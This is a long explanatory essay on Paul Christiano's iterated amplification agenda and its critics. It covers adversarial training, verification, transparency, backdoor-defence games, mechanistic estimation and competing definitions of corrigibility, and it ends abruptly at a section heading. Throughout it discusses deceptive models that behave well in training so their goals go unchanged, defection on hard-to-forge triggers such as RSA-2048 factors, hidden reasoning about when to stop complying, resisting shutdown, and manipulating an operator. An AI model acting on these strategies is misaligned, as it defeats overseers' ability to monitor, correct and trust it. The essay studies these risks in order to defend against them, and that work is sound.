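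A malign failure is possible because training selects a model for its behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Christiano imagines that aliens simulate human evolution to train mathematicians, then take some people out of the simulation and give them problems to solve. Everyone solves them faithfully, especially after the aliens have spent several generations removing anyone who doesn't. But perhaps these people work only because they expect to die otherwise and would stop as soon as they could escape, which no test of their mathematics would reveal.

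Hubinger and others use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a model's own goal match its training goal. Hubinger was most concerned about models that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there. A model might also be what he calls deceptive, working out what its developers reward and behaving accordingly during training so that they don't change its goal.

The line between the two kinds of failure isn't always clear. If a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies that prediction, a small error in the prediction makes the whole search work against the person. Christiano hoped that training for corrigible behaviour would sharpen the distinction, but called this hope highly speculative.

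Yudkowsky thought Christiano tended to assume that training for X produces X. Yudkowsky expected it to produce something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles". Christiano replied that if a model does badly on new data, developers can train it on that data and repeat. That works for benign failures, but not for a failure that leaves nobody able to retrain the model.

### Searching for the failure

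Christiano discussed three techniques for improving worst-case performance. He had invented none of them and described himself as an outsider to all three fields. He thought each would work much better if the overseer were significantly smarter than the model. Such an overseer could recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's response, though this might require informed oversight. Developers would then have the concrete goal of finding a model that never produces a response the overseer would call catastrophic. He suspected that other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined checking models much smarter than the overseer.

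The red team in adversarial training can be a second model, called the adversary. As Dai had objected, its search will miss some failures. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only 34. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so it will produce failures that the search never found.

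He suggested several ways to make the search easier. Developers could amplify the adversary, or give it tools for reading the model's internal workings. They could count the adversary as successful if it gets the model to think in a way that might lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. They could also let the adversary alter some of the model's internal calculations directly, though with too much freedom it could make any model fail.

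Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a harmless task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a generator produces continuations of a text, and a classifier filters out any that describe somebody being injured. The researchers trained the classifier on failures found by people, some of whom used a tool built to help them. They could set the filter very conservatively, which made failures rare but also made improvements hard to measure, because so few errors were left to sample. In a discussion of the project, one participant was most excited about techniques that could find errors even when they are extremely rare.

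### Proving that there is no failure

Verification means trying to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Developers can't check every input, since even 100 yes-or-no values can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, and proofs about models complex enough to be interesting are extremely hard to construct. Christiano didn't think this was hopeless if developers could train the model to be easy to verify and only had to prove a simple property that the model satisfied comfortably.

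He worried more about what the proof should establish, because nobody can write down a definition of catastrophic behaviour. He offered three partial answers:

- Developers could train a slow, reliable model of the overseer and prove that the fast model never does anything the slow one would call catastrophic. This moves the problem to the slow model, but speed matters less there because nobody has to run it once the fast model is in use.
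- If developers have a trustworthy model of the person at the start of the process, amplification gives them a trustworthy model of the first overseer. They can use it to verify the next agent, amplify that agent, and go on in the same way.
- They could do without a definition by giving an adversary more freedom than a real attacker would have. If even this adversary can't cause a catastrophe, no real input can, and a well-chosen kind of freedom makes that much easier to prove than checking every input.

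The second answer still requires a trustworthy model of a person. Christiano thought this might be possible if the first round covered only a narrow range of questions or used weaker models, or if the process started from explicit rules of reasoning instead of a person.

A reader objected that verification methods generally assume they can consult the definition of bad behaviour quickly and as often as they like, but consulting an amplified overseer takes a lot of computation. Christiano answered that running the definition would take only somewhat more computation than running the model. The reader suggested that verification would need many more consultations than training does, and that the gap would widen as the model's environment became more complex. Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds in general. He said verification might add little to the total computation if the safety property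 is easy to satisfy and the task takes nearly all the model's capacity. The reader agreed that the computation required wasn't a clear obstacle.

### Looking inside the model

Transparency means examining how a model reaches its outputs, which could reveal a hidden goal. Christiano thought this approach much more promising for malign failures, in which a model pursues such a goal, than for benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence. He argued that gradient descent improves only the parts of a model that affect its behaviour on the training inputs. A part that had no effect during training couldn't have become intelligent, so a hidden goal would have to use parts that were already active. An overseer could therefore look for the goal while the model processed its ordinary training data, without having to guess which unfamiliar input would trigger the failure. Christiano warned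 that this argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

Understanding what a model is thinking probably requires someone much smarter than the model. Amplification could provide such an overseer if the overseer stayed smarter than the model in each round. Methods developed on today's weaker models might then remain useful as AI improves.

When the overseer finds a failure, developers could create training data that corrects it, but each correction also selects for models whose failures the overseer can't understand. After many rounds, only these incomprehensible failures might be left. Christiano thought developers should train against the failures they found only if they had great faith in their transparency methods. Otherwise, he thought they should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

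He ended the post by saying that all of these approaches seemed very difficult, but that he hadn't seen a convincing deal-breaker and hoped they would work better in combination. The reader who had raised concerns about the resources needed for verification was less hopeful. This reader thought each technique would remove some failures, but saw no way to show that any one technique had removed them all.

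### Inputs that nobody can construct

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce in advance. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody has found. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the factors and then act against its users. Adversarial training would never expose this model, because an adversary that had to supply a real input would first have to factor the number. But the model could still act if somebody later published the factors. A deceptive model could use any sign that is easy to recognise and hard to forge.

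The overseer therefore has to accept a relaxed test. The adversary describes an input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer works out from the model's internals what the model would do. Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input and set two conditions. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves badly, if one exists. The test also has to limit what the adversary can describe, because every model would fail if the adversary could propose "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone".

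Hubinger replaced the ban on such descriptions with a probability. M is the model and Amp(M) is the same model amplified. Amp(M) plays the adversary and proposes a description α. It then estimates how likely an input x is to fit α once the model is in use, and how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does. The training penalty is

P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x | x fits α)

If the factors have a 10 per cent chance of appearing, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving when they do, the penalty is the product, 0.09. The adversary is now allowed to describe "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", because a safe model is very unlikely to meet any. However, the overseer has to estimate these probabilities well, including for situations it can't sample.

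Hubinger calls the danger of having a model supervise itself the recursion problem. If a model M is deceptive, a team made of copies of M may be deceptive as well. He too would have an amplified earlier version of M check M, often enough that M never became able to fool it.

The overseer starts out uncertain, so a model that hides its workings fails the test by default. Any model, good or bad, passes only if it can convince the overseer that it is safe. Hubinger thought the hardest condition to meet was finding a model that is competitive, safe, and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. In effect, Amp(M) must have more information about M than M has. He concluded that the method should mostly work if such transparency is possible and has little chance of working otherwise.

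He sketched two ways to achieve this. Developers could build the model with separate parts for its picture of the world, its method of planning and its goal, so that the overseer could inspect the goal directly. One reader doubted this, since there are probably many ways to be intelligent that don't divide into such parts. Alternatively, developers could train a model that has a picture of the world but no goal, and leave the decisions to people. Another reader asked how such a model would predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch. It might have to work out whether Apple's engineers could overcome some technical problem, and so search for a solution itself, even though it was supposed to do no such search.

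Another objection to any penalty of this kind is that training a model until the overseer finds nothing wrong may produce a model that is good at hiding problems from the overseer. Hubinger replied that the penalty has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage, the model isn't trying to trick anyone, and the risk is the ordinary one that it fits the overseer's mistakes. He hoped to reduce this risk by checking for a simple condition that rules out deception, such as myopia, in which the model chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences.

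### Scoring the signal and the model separately

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applied the same distinction to the whole field, having found that earlier work concentrated on the training signal at the expense of the trained model. By then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he judged each proposal on four questions:

| Criterion | Question |
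|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would a model that really pursued its training goal be a good one? |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that pursues that goal? |
| Training competitiveness | Can a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing the lead? |
| Performance competitiveness | Can the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? |

Five of the eleven proposals are versions of amplification, and none of the five relies on amplification alone. Four add relaxed adversarial training. In the fifth, a person with access to an earlier version of the model periodically inspects the new one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

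For the version that imitates the amplified system, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is aligned, and inner alignment depends on whether the inspections can catch deception. Inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, because a deceptive model might conceal the evidence. The inspector is always at least as capable as the system the model learned to imitate, but the model may learn to do the same work more efficiently, as it must for training to be affordable, and so become more capable than that system. Deception may also be easier to hide than to detect, even when the inspector is more capable than the model.

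Separate scores make it easier to see how much success in the earlier rounds would help. Perfect decomposition and perfect agreement between overseers would improve the answer to the first question but would not answer the second. They would still help with the second indirectly, because better overseers would also be better at inspection.

In July 2020 Christiano gave another reason to expect trouble on the second question. Any learner must start with a prior, a set of expectations about which patterns are likely. A neural network's prior differs from the one people would choose on reflection, so the network may generalise in ways they don't endorse. Christiano argued that this was probably harmful even though safe and unsafe systems would use the same kind of network, because a poor prior does more damage on some questions than on others. An agent trying to help people may have to answer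 the worst-affected questions, which an agent with a simple goal may never face. He therefore treated finding a better prior as a safety problem, and hoped that people with amplified help could judge which general beliefs about the world a learner should start from.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano explains why he didn't want to depend on how networks happen to generalise. Most techniques for preventing serious deception work only if networks generalise favourably. He sought techniques for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure, and acknowledged that this was a much higher standard.

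### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano later studied a simplified version of the problem in which researchers can prove things. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), describe a game with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a normal function f.
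2. The referee draws a random trigger x* from that source.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, that gives the opposite answer to f on x* and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the complete function and has to judge only the input at hand. This is easier than searching a model for an unknown trigger, and it suits AI safety because a monitor can run while the model is in use. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical.

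If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class is: the size of the largest set of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, the probability is at least 99.85 per cent. The defender learns the function afresh from a small random sample, predicts the answer to the suspicious input, repeats this many times and takes a vote. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs on which f* differs from f, so the vote usually recovers the normal answer.

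This defence takes exponential time, but it becomes practical when the class of functions can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that the exception for the trigger looks like the rest of it.

Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, allow a much faster defence. The defender counts the questions on the path the input takes and rejects the input if there are too many. For a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints and a tolerated error of 1 per cent, the limit is 16 questions. An exception that affects very few inputs needs a long path in either the normal tree or the altered one, and random inputs to a normal tree seldom take such a path. The defender doesn't need to learn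 what the tree does. Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind mechanistic, because they use how the function computes its answer. They have few other examples, and one obvious extension fails because Thomas Read found a formula in which a hidden trigger produces no unusual pattern at any single step.

The researchers studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive models. The normal function stands for a cooperative model, the altered function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because a deceptive model's trigger would come from its design and training data rather than a random draw. Relearning the function is also a poor remedy if learning produced the deception. They thought mechanistic defences would carry over better, if somebody could find them. Ordinary training is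 unlikely to scramble a network exactly as the construction in their proof does, but a trained network may still be hard to read. Unlike the defender in the game, developers have the advantage of being able to watch the whole of training. Similarly, anyone who saw the key used to build the altered circuit in the proof could easily find the trigger.

### Estimating rare failures

ARC, where Christiano did this work, has since tried to develop a method based on that advantage. Its mechanistic estimates are meant to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's weights, instead of relying on an overseer's judgment as Hubinger's approach would have.

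ARC's best working example, for simple networks, starts from averages, spreads and similar statistics that describe the inputs. It uses these to calculate the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, through to the output, without running any individual input through the network. ARC hopes to break the calculation into pieces whose interactions can't hide anything. Examining one neuron at a time wouldn't achieve this, because deception would lie in how neurons interact, not in any single neuron. Each piece therefore has to be simple and independent of the others.

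ARC allows sampling to find out what inputs the model will receive, because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often, for example, people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The researcher who described the programme argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped people's questions to fool the developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so.

For a trained network, the estimator also needs a usable description of the structure that training added. The researcher suggested that a model such as AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, might have a compact description, because the rules and the training program are enough to recreate it. It is still unclear how to use such a description in an estimate. He wrote that good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge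 red flag".

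## What property each round is supposed to preserve

Estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe requires some idea of how a good model behaves. The argument by induction needs something stricter, a single property that the human starts with and that every amplification and distillation preserves. In ALBA that property was alignment, which Christiano treated separately from an agent's capacity, roughly how much it can do. He admitted in the same text that both notions were fuzzy and that the argument needed a theory of them. By April 2018 he had described the property in four different ways.

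### Aligned at a given capacity

In the original version, amplification makes an agent more capable while preserving its alignment. This works for an agent whose only flaw is weakness. Christiano's usual example of such an agent was a model trained on questions with known answers. On inputs like its training data, the model is basically trying to do what its trainers want, and it does harm only through incompetence.

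Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* that alignment has no meaning apart from capacity. In his example, r is a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought of. The human, B₀, trains a reward r₁ for a limited agent A₁. With more time and computing power, A₁ becomes B₁, which supplies the reward r₂ for A₂, and so on:

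B₀ → r₁ → A₁ → B₁ → r₂ → A₂ → …

If people never look for stranger test cases, the best they can hope for is that the rewards get closer to r. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to overwhelm the whole system, and its overseer fully agrees because the two have the same objective. The agent then pushes the world into circumstances nobody considered and maximises r there, probably with disastrous results. Capacity increased along the chain without any goal drifting. Armstrong thought one could place the failure at several points in the chain, including the human.

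Christiano thought it was reasonable to doubt his abstractions, and called them "a likely place for my entire approach to break down". But he thought the objection failed if "aligned" meant that an agent does its best to do what people want on every input, not only everyday ones. An overseer isn't doing its best for people if it could have left them in control but instead chooses a reward plainly at odds with their interests. The agent also doesn't have to know what people want in every exotic situation. Christiano said he could try his best to help an alien that shared none of his mental machinery.

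Christiano granted that a trained model may generalise catastrophically to new situations, and Armstrong said this probably summarised his whole objection. Christiano answered that a model trained on the correct reward could fail in the same way, so this was a problem for robust machine learning, not for ALBA. Armstrong replied that if nothing was wrong with the reward, ALBA was unnecessarily complicated. Another participant pointed out that amplified overseers are meant to consider more consequences than the first human could, so the rewards need not be limited to r.

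Armstrong's example is a good argument against defining alignment as agreement on tested cases. Christiano avoids this problem by defining alignment in terms of what an agent intends, but establishing that intent requires informed oversight and the worst-case techniques.

### Benign

Christiano told Armstrong that "benign" was more likely to be a useful concept, though still extremely informal. A benign agent optimises in accordance with its users' preferences. He combined this with the idea of an act-based agent, which considers its user's short-term wants rather than their ultimate values.

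Under this definition, a benign act-based agent needs no special incentive to turn off when the overseer presses the off switch, because it does what the overseer prefers. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being shut down or having its goal changed, since either would make most goals harder to achieve.

Small errors can add up even when each agent is benign. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its preferences. If it has inherited a slightly distorted version of the overseer's preferences, its successors will inherit that distortion and may add more.

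### Corrigible

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano wrote that he "should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity". A corrigible agent helps its operators to find out whether they built the right AI and to correct their mistakes. It keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences and stay in effective control of their resources, and helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing these things. Other researchers had mostly used the word for narrower behaviour such as respecting an off switch.

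Corrigibility is meant to handle the inherited distortion. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only approximately still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. It therefore builds successors that share those preferences more closely than it does. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction and compared a series of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

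A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not his, shows what the basin is supposed to contribute. Let e be the distance between what an agent aims at and what its operator wants, and suppose each round adds an error d. Without correction, e reaches 100d after a hundred rounds. If each agent instead removes a fifth of the distance it inherits, then

e(n+1) = 0.8 e(n) + d

and e never exceeds 5d, however many rounds follow. The correction works only while the agent remains corrigible, so one large error can still end it. Christiano accepted that some changes to an agent would look small and yet push it out of the basin. He hoped the basin would at least let researchers treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight deviation.

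He also distinguished this from deferring as a means to an end. An agent that cooperates because cooperation serves its own version of the operator's long-term values becomes an adversary as soon as that version differs slightly from the operator's values.

Armstrong tested the concept in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) with the valet of an ageing billionaire, who asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet would be manipulating him by putting the worst photographs of one nephew on top, but not by bringing a representative selection. But the billionaire might instead want to give the money to a good charity, have only vague ideas of what makes one good, and ask the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animals or health, or appeal to his emotions. Each choice fits the billionaire's vague ideas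 and may lead to a different charity.

Armstrong concluded that an AI can be corrigible over the long term only if it works out what people truly value, and that once it has done so, corrigibility adds little. Forbidding particular methods of manipulation wouldn't help if the AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He thought weaker forms of corrigibility could still be useful for building safe systems.

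Christiano agreed that the concept "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method would ensure it. He suggested a test in which the operator asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it wants to change the operator's beliefs, the operator tells it to stop. If it hides its aim, further questions force it to invent more and more lies. Christiano saw no middle ground between a corrigible AI and one carrying out an elaborate deception. Armstrong replied that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. The charity case is even harder, because the valet may have nothing to hide.

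### Trying to do what the operator wants

In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. An aligned AI can still make honest mistakes, including moral errors. For example, an assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is aligned, even if H prefers oranges.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. "Trying" can't simply mean pursuing whatever the training process rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans have many other aims. Whether a system is "trying" may also be a meaningless question for very weak systems that can't recognise or communicate with H. In the 2018 experiments, the first agent answers at random, so an induction based on this definition would have to start from the human alone.

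That starting point is less secure than ALBA's base case suggests. When somebody asked whether a very weak-willed person is aligned with himself, Christiano answered that a person can't be described very precisely as having values until combined with some process of deliberation, and that different processes give somewhat different values. He wrote that a human without such a process is unlikely to be aligned with anything. He didn't expect the choice of process to matter much, though he said it could. He also thought researchers could build a corrigible AI without defining agency, just as someone can design a sail without a complete definition of wind.

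### Why corrigibility might be easy to learn

*Act based agents*, on Arbital, gives Christiano's basic reason for optimism: "You need only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they don't want to be killed. He later made the same argument about lying and the off button. An AI that considers an action because it would mislead someone should find it easy to predict that the person would object, since this is easier than devising the deception.

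Alex Zhu developed the case in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). Christiano asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts and endorsed the final text as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu begins with a chain in which a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for 100 layers. The last assistant may have an extremely distorted idea of what the operator cares about. The property to preserve is therefore closer to alignment combined with extreme caution about whether the agent is aligned. When a newly trained agent isn't sure what its overseer would approve of, it asks. The overseer's assistants answer if they are confident and otherwise ask the human.

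Two intuitions support the hope that this caution survives where detailed values would not. The first is that corrigibility has a simple core, so a powerful learner should be able to acquire it. The second is that a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more corrigible. Zhu compares such an agent to people who care about the truth and know they have biases. They look for their blind spots, so their beliefs tend to improve even if they start out wrong about a great deal. He adds that the agents must be reliable, because a corrigible agent that "goes insane" doesn't stay corrigible.

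In 2017 Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and that would be important in analysing AI systems. In the 2018 prize thread, a commenter who wasn't competing argued that alignment depends on decisions in extreme situations, which are hard to test even in the first round. Christiano replied that the scheme required corrigibility to make sense and be easy enough to learn, which he thought was probably true but "far from certain". It also required techniques that prevent catastrophic failures outside the training distribution, and he was even less confident about those. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his entire agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be robust or safely learnable.

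Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. He doubted that a model could learn it from human-labelled examples, because deferring to others is an unnatural pattern for an intelligent system. One participant compared training for corrigibility to training a model to believe that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) while still doing well at everything else. The same participant imagined an agent that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on acting corrigibly and a hidden 1 per cent on working out when it could safely stop. Christiano said that such an agent was never in the basin. The basin protects against gradual drift, and the worst-case techniques are meant to detect the hidden 1 per cent.

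### Learning it from a person

In 2018 Wei Dai asked whether corrigibility can be learned safely from a person. He suspected that low-bandwidth oversight would lose helpfulness, just as it loses the skill of translation. The low-bandwidth version of the scheme depends heavily on the answer, because its first agent sees too little to learn anyone's values and is supposed to learn only corrigibility from the human. After many rounds, the agent is supposed to become able to learn values from an outside user, and its corrigibility should make it want to help that user.

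Christiano's argument about vague understanding partly answers the question, since an overseer who sees only short messages could plausibly learn to reject a plan to disable an off switch. But manipulation often depends on context. No single photograph in the billionaire's album is manipulative, so an overseer who looks at them one at a time would have to know to ask how the valet chose and ordered them. The parts of corrigibility that are easiest to learn from fragments may not be the ones that protect an operator from a clever assistant.

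Dai also raised an objection that applies even if the agent learns corrigibility perfectly. Suppose an honest AI has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy and offers to explain the arguments for and against some value. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong, and comes to believe something false. Dai asked whether the AI should then be corrigible to the user's original self or to the current one. He argued that if it is the original self, nothing pushes the AI back towards the original belief, so there is no basin of attraction. If it is the current self, the basin becomes a moving target, which the AI itself can move.

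Christiano chose the current user and accepted that the AI could change what the user wants. In the calculation above, e is the distance from what the operator wants now, so it can stay below 5d forever even if the operator's wishes move arbitrarily far from where they began. Christiano wanted the AI to influence those wishes only in ways the user wants, leaving people no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He thought compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and other social changes of recent centuries had plausibly changed people's values against their wishes more than AI would. He considered value drift a real problem but a significantly lower priority than corrigibility.

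A successful induction on corrigibility would therefore leave an operator in control but would not preserve the operator's original values. This is weaker than a reader might expect from Cotra's summary, though Christiano considered it enough to avert catastrophe.

### Attempts at a formal account

Jessica Taylor doubted in 2017 that anyone could analyse the scheme formally with the philosophical tools then available. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, she wrote that capability amplification and informed oversight both require a mathematical model of humans as agents with limited computing power. No existing model of agents would make a scheme like HCH work, and anyone who found one would still have to show that humans fit it. Analysing an agent's power in general would also require theories of decision-making and of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that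 follow from what one knows). The argument for ALBA was that each part plausibly works, and she thought such arguments gave researchers little to build a proof on. She still expected Christiano's notion of corrigibility to become an important tool.

Christiano expected that researchers could analyse all these parts given realistic philosophical progress. They might need only an abstraction such as optimisation power, not a model of limited reasoners. He agreed that the result wouldn't be a formal argument, and aimed for an argument based on plausible, strongly supported empirical assumptions.

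Dai could see only two ways to justify that much confidence. Researchers could understand what good reasoning is and why a particular algorithm approximates it, or they could show that the system reaches nearly the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions. A learned imitation of a person is too opaque for the first approach, and he saw no way to get enough evidence for the second. Christiano thought it was enough to show that the system is competent and doesn't optimise for anything bad. He compared an opaque component to a toaster built by a less capable engineer whom he had watched at work. He could sensibly use the toaster without any theory of how engineers design them. Dai answered that the learned component would be doing the reasoning, whereas a toaster isn't supposed to influence anyone's reasoning.

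Zhu's FAQ says researchers could settle the question by formalising corrigibility, proving that a broad basin of corrigibility exists, and then proving that machine learning systems past some low threshold land in that basin and stay there. The FAQ lists this among the most important open problems in Christiano's agenda.

Later researchers have defined corrigibility more exactly, but mostly in a narrower sense. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, reports that some leading AI companies have adopted corrigibility as a goal since researchers proposed it in 2014. Nayebi (2026) restates five conditions from that early work, the first of which is that an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to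 its goal. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that earlier work hadn't specified any goal that is both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Hudson offers a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up, and it is scored on this prediction, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them.

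Hudson's definition is much more precise than Christiano's, but it concerns the incentives that one goal creates. The induction also needs a proof that a team of corrigible agents is corrigible, and that a model trained by that team is corrigible. Hudson's definition provides neither, and it covers only part of Christiano's list, which includes keeping operators informed and helping them clarify what they want. Other researchers have proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, but they still describe the basin of attraction as a hypothesis. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates Christiano's intuition that such agents are possible from iterated amplification, which it describes as only "supposedly" offering a way to build them.

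## The charge that the hard problem was moved, not solved

By the spring of 2018, several critics doubted that iterated amplification offered a way to build such agents. They argued that it replaces the alignment problem with smaller ones, at least one of which is just as hard. Christiano raised the same possibility himself in *Prize for probable problems*, which listed six obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach. One was that closer study might show that amplification "isn't getting around the fundamental problems" that interested the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In that case, amplification would work only after researchers had learned much more about what makes thinking effective.

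### A prize for finding fatal flaws

Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Entrants had until 20 April to post a link to a paper, an essay or some code, and could enter work they had already published. He would award the money to his one to three favourite entries, and did not promise that his choices would be defensible. He warned that the contest wasn't meant to be fair. He hadn't explained his ideas clearly, so even if the ideas were badly mistaken, people might find it hard to say why.

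He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he wanted an entrant to take one and show that all the natural fixes fail, rather than add to the list. Entries could rely on strange situations, because he hoped for a method that would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions. When a participant asked for examples, he named three arguments that had changed his mind, none of which needed difficult mathematics. One had made him lower his aims for security amplification, and another had left him pessimistic about using many competing predictors.

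The other five obstacles on his list were that some parts of thinking can be neither safely learned from a person nor safely divided; that amplification may magnify certain errors beyond control; that corrigibility may be incoherent or too hard to learn; that safety in the worst case may be unattainable; and that informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well. Any one of the six might be fatal. If, to use invented numbers, the scheme had a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one, independently of the others, its chance of getting past them all would be 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 26 per cent. In reality the chances are connected, because better amplification would provide better overseers and so help with several of the other problems.

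Wei Dai won $5,000 for his points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A contributor writing as eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that meta-execution can run any program. Christiano called this argument an intuition pump for why security amplification may be harder than it looks. Saunders won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Christiano considered this explanation a clarification rather than a new observation. None of the three entries showed that the scheme could not be repaired. Christiano wrote that the contest had helped clarify his thinking and had shown him where he could make his research easier to engage with.

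The winning arguments concerned particular parts of the scheme. Other entries questioned whether dividing alignment into these parts had achieved anything.

### Distilling the human's values directly

The second half of eric_langlois's comment, which did not win, starts from how people would naturally use their assistants. It is easy and tempting to ask what an action would lead to, ask how good that outcome is, and repeat for many actions. This is a search, and it goes wrong if the human misjudges some outcomes, so the human has to follow careful rules when using the system. But eric_langlois thought that nobody could write those rules down, or that doing so would be as hard as writing safe rules for an ordinary computer with a processor and memory.

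The rest of the argument is about what distillation would have to preserve:

1. If the final agent is aligned with the human, it must represent the human's values at least implicitly, since someone could infer them from its behaviour.
2. Every earlier agent must represent them too, so every distillation has to preserve them.
3. If researchers could prove that distillation preserves these implicit values, a similar procedure could plausibly extract them from the human directly.
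4. Developers could then train a powerful agent to act on those values and leave out all the rounds in between.

Another participant replied that in the low-bandwidth version of the scheme the first agent learns corrigibility, not values. The critic answered that the same argument applies equally to corrigibility. If each distillation preserves the human's corrigibility, developers could distil it from the human once and train a powerful agent that has it.

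Christiano replied that distillation starts with a powerful agent that is already aligned and produces a faster one. He agreed that if someone could do this without first having the more powerful agent, they could skip amplification and go straight to the goal. This answers the argument's third step, because a proof that students inherit good behaviour from stronger teachers wouldn't cover a powerful student whose only teacher is an ordinary person, which is the situation amplification is supposed to avoid.

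However, the reply relies more heavily on the amplified teacher and doesn't address the first half of the argument. The teacher is safe only if the human can use many assistants without setting up a harmful search, and Christiano had conceded elsewhere that good sense alone wouldn't ensure this. The reply therefore shows that amplification has a purpose, but the rules for carrying it out safely are still missing.

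A different participant asked why developers couldn't simply train a well-calibrated model of human preferences and have the AI ask when it was unsure. Building a model that stays accurate in new situations would be hard, but the participant thought an AI would probably need to solve that problem anyway before it could take over the world. If learning methods generalised that well, developers could train a model of their values and use it as the AI's goal. A defender of the scheme replied that the amplified team should deal with new situations well, because it would break a decision down until it had covered everything relevant, but was less sure that this ability would survive distillation.

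### Assuming every listed problem solved

Another entrant, writing as lucarade, argued that the scheme would fail to produce a corrigible agent even if Christiano were granted nearly everything he had asked for. Lucarade assumed that security amplification removes every human weakness, voting makes the agents reliable, the overseer has all the information it needs, and the worst-case techniques prevent sudden betrayal. Lucarade also assumed that the experts who act as overseers are willing to put in the time and always behave corrigibly.

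One reason is that the student sees what the overseer does but not the memories behind it. If an expert rejects a plan because of something that happened years ago, the student will look for the reason in the plan itself and learn a false rule. It learns to imitate corrigible behavior without learning the concept of corrigibility. Thousands of copies then share the same slight error, and a vote among them can't remove it, because each copy judges the others by the same distorted standard. Over many rounds, the errors accumulate in something like a random walk.

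The other main reason is that the world changes. An agent can't work out the consequences of its actions from the laws of physics, so it relies on rules of thumb. A response that is safe today may be catastrophic once those rules no longer hold. An agent that understood corrigibility could adapt, unlike one that had only learned the behaviour. The entrant thought that fixing this might require teaching the AI human values, in which case iterated amplification would have no advantage over trying to teach them from the start.

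This argument draws more directly on Christiano's admissions than any of the others, since it rests on the claim that his list of unsolved problems is incomplete. Its weak point is the assumption that small errors accumulate without correction, because Christiano's broad basin of attraction is meant to correct them. The entrant's random walk requires that basin to be absent or too weak, which the argument doesn't establish, though nobody has shown that the basin exists either.

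### The king and his ministers

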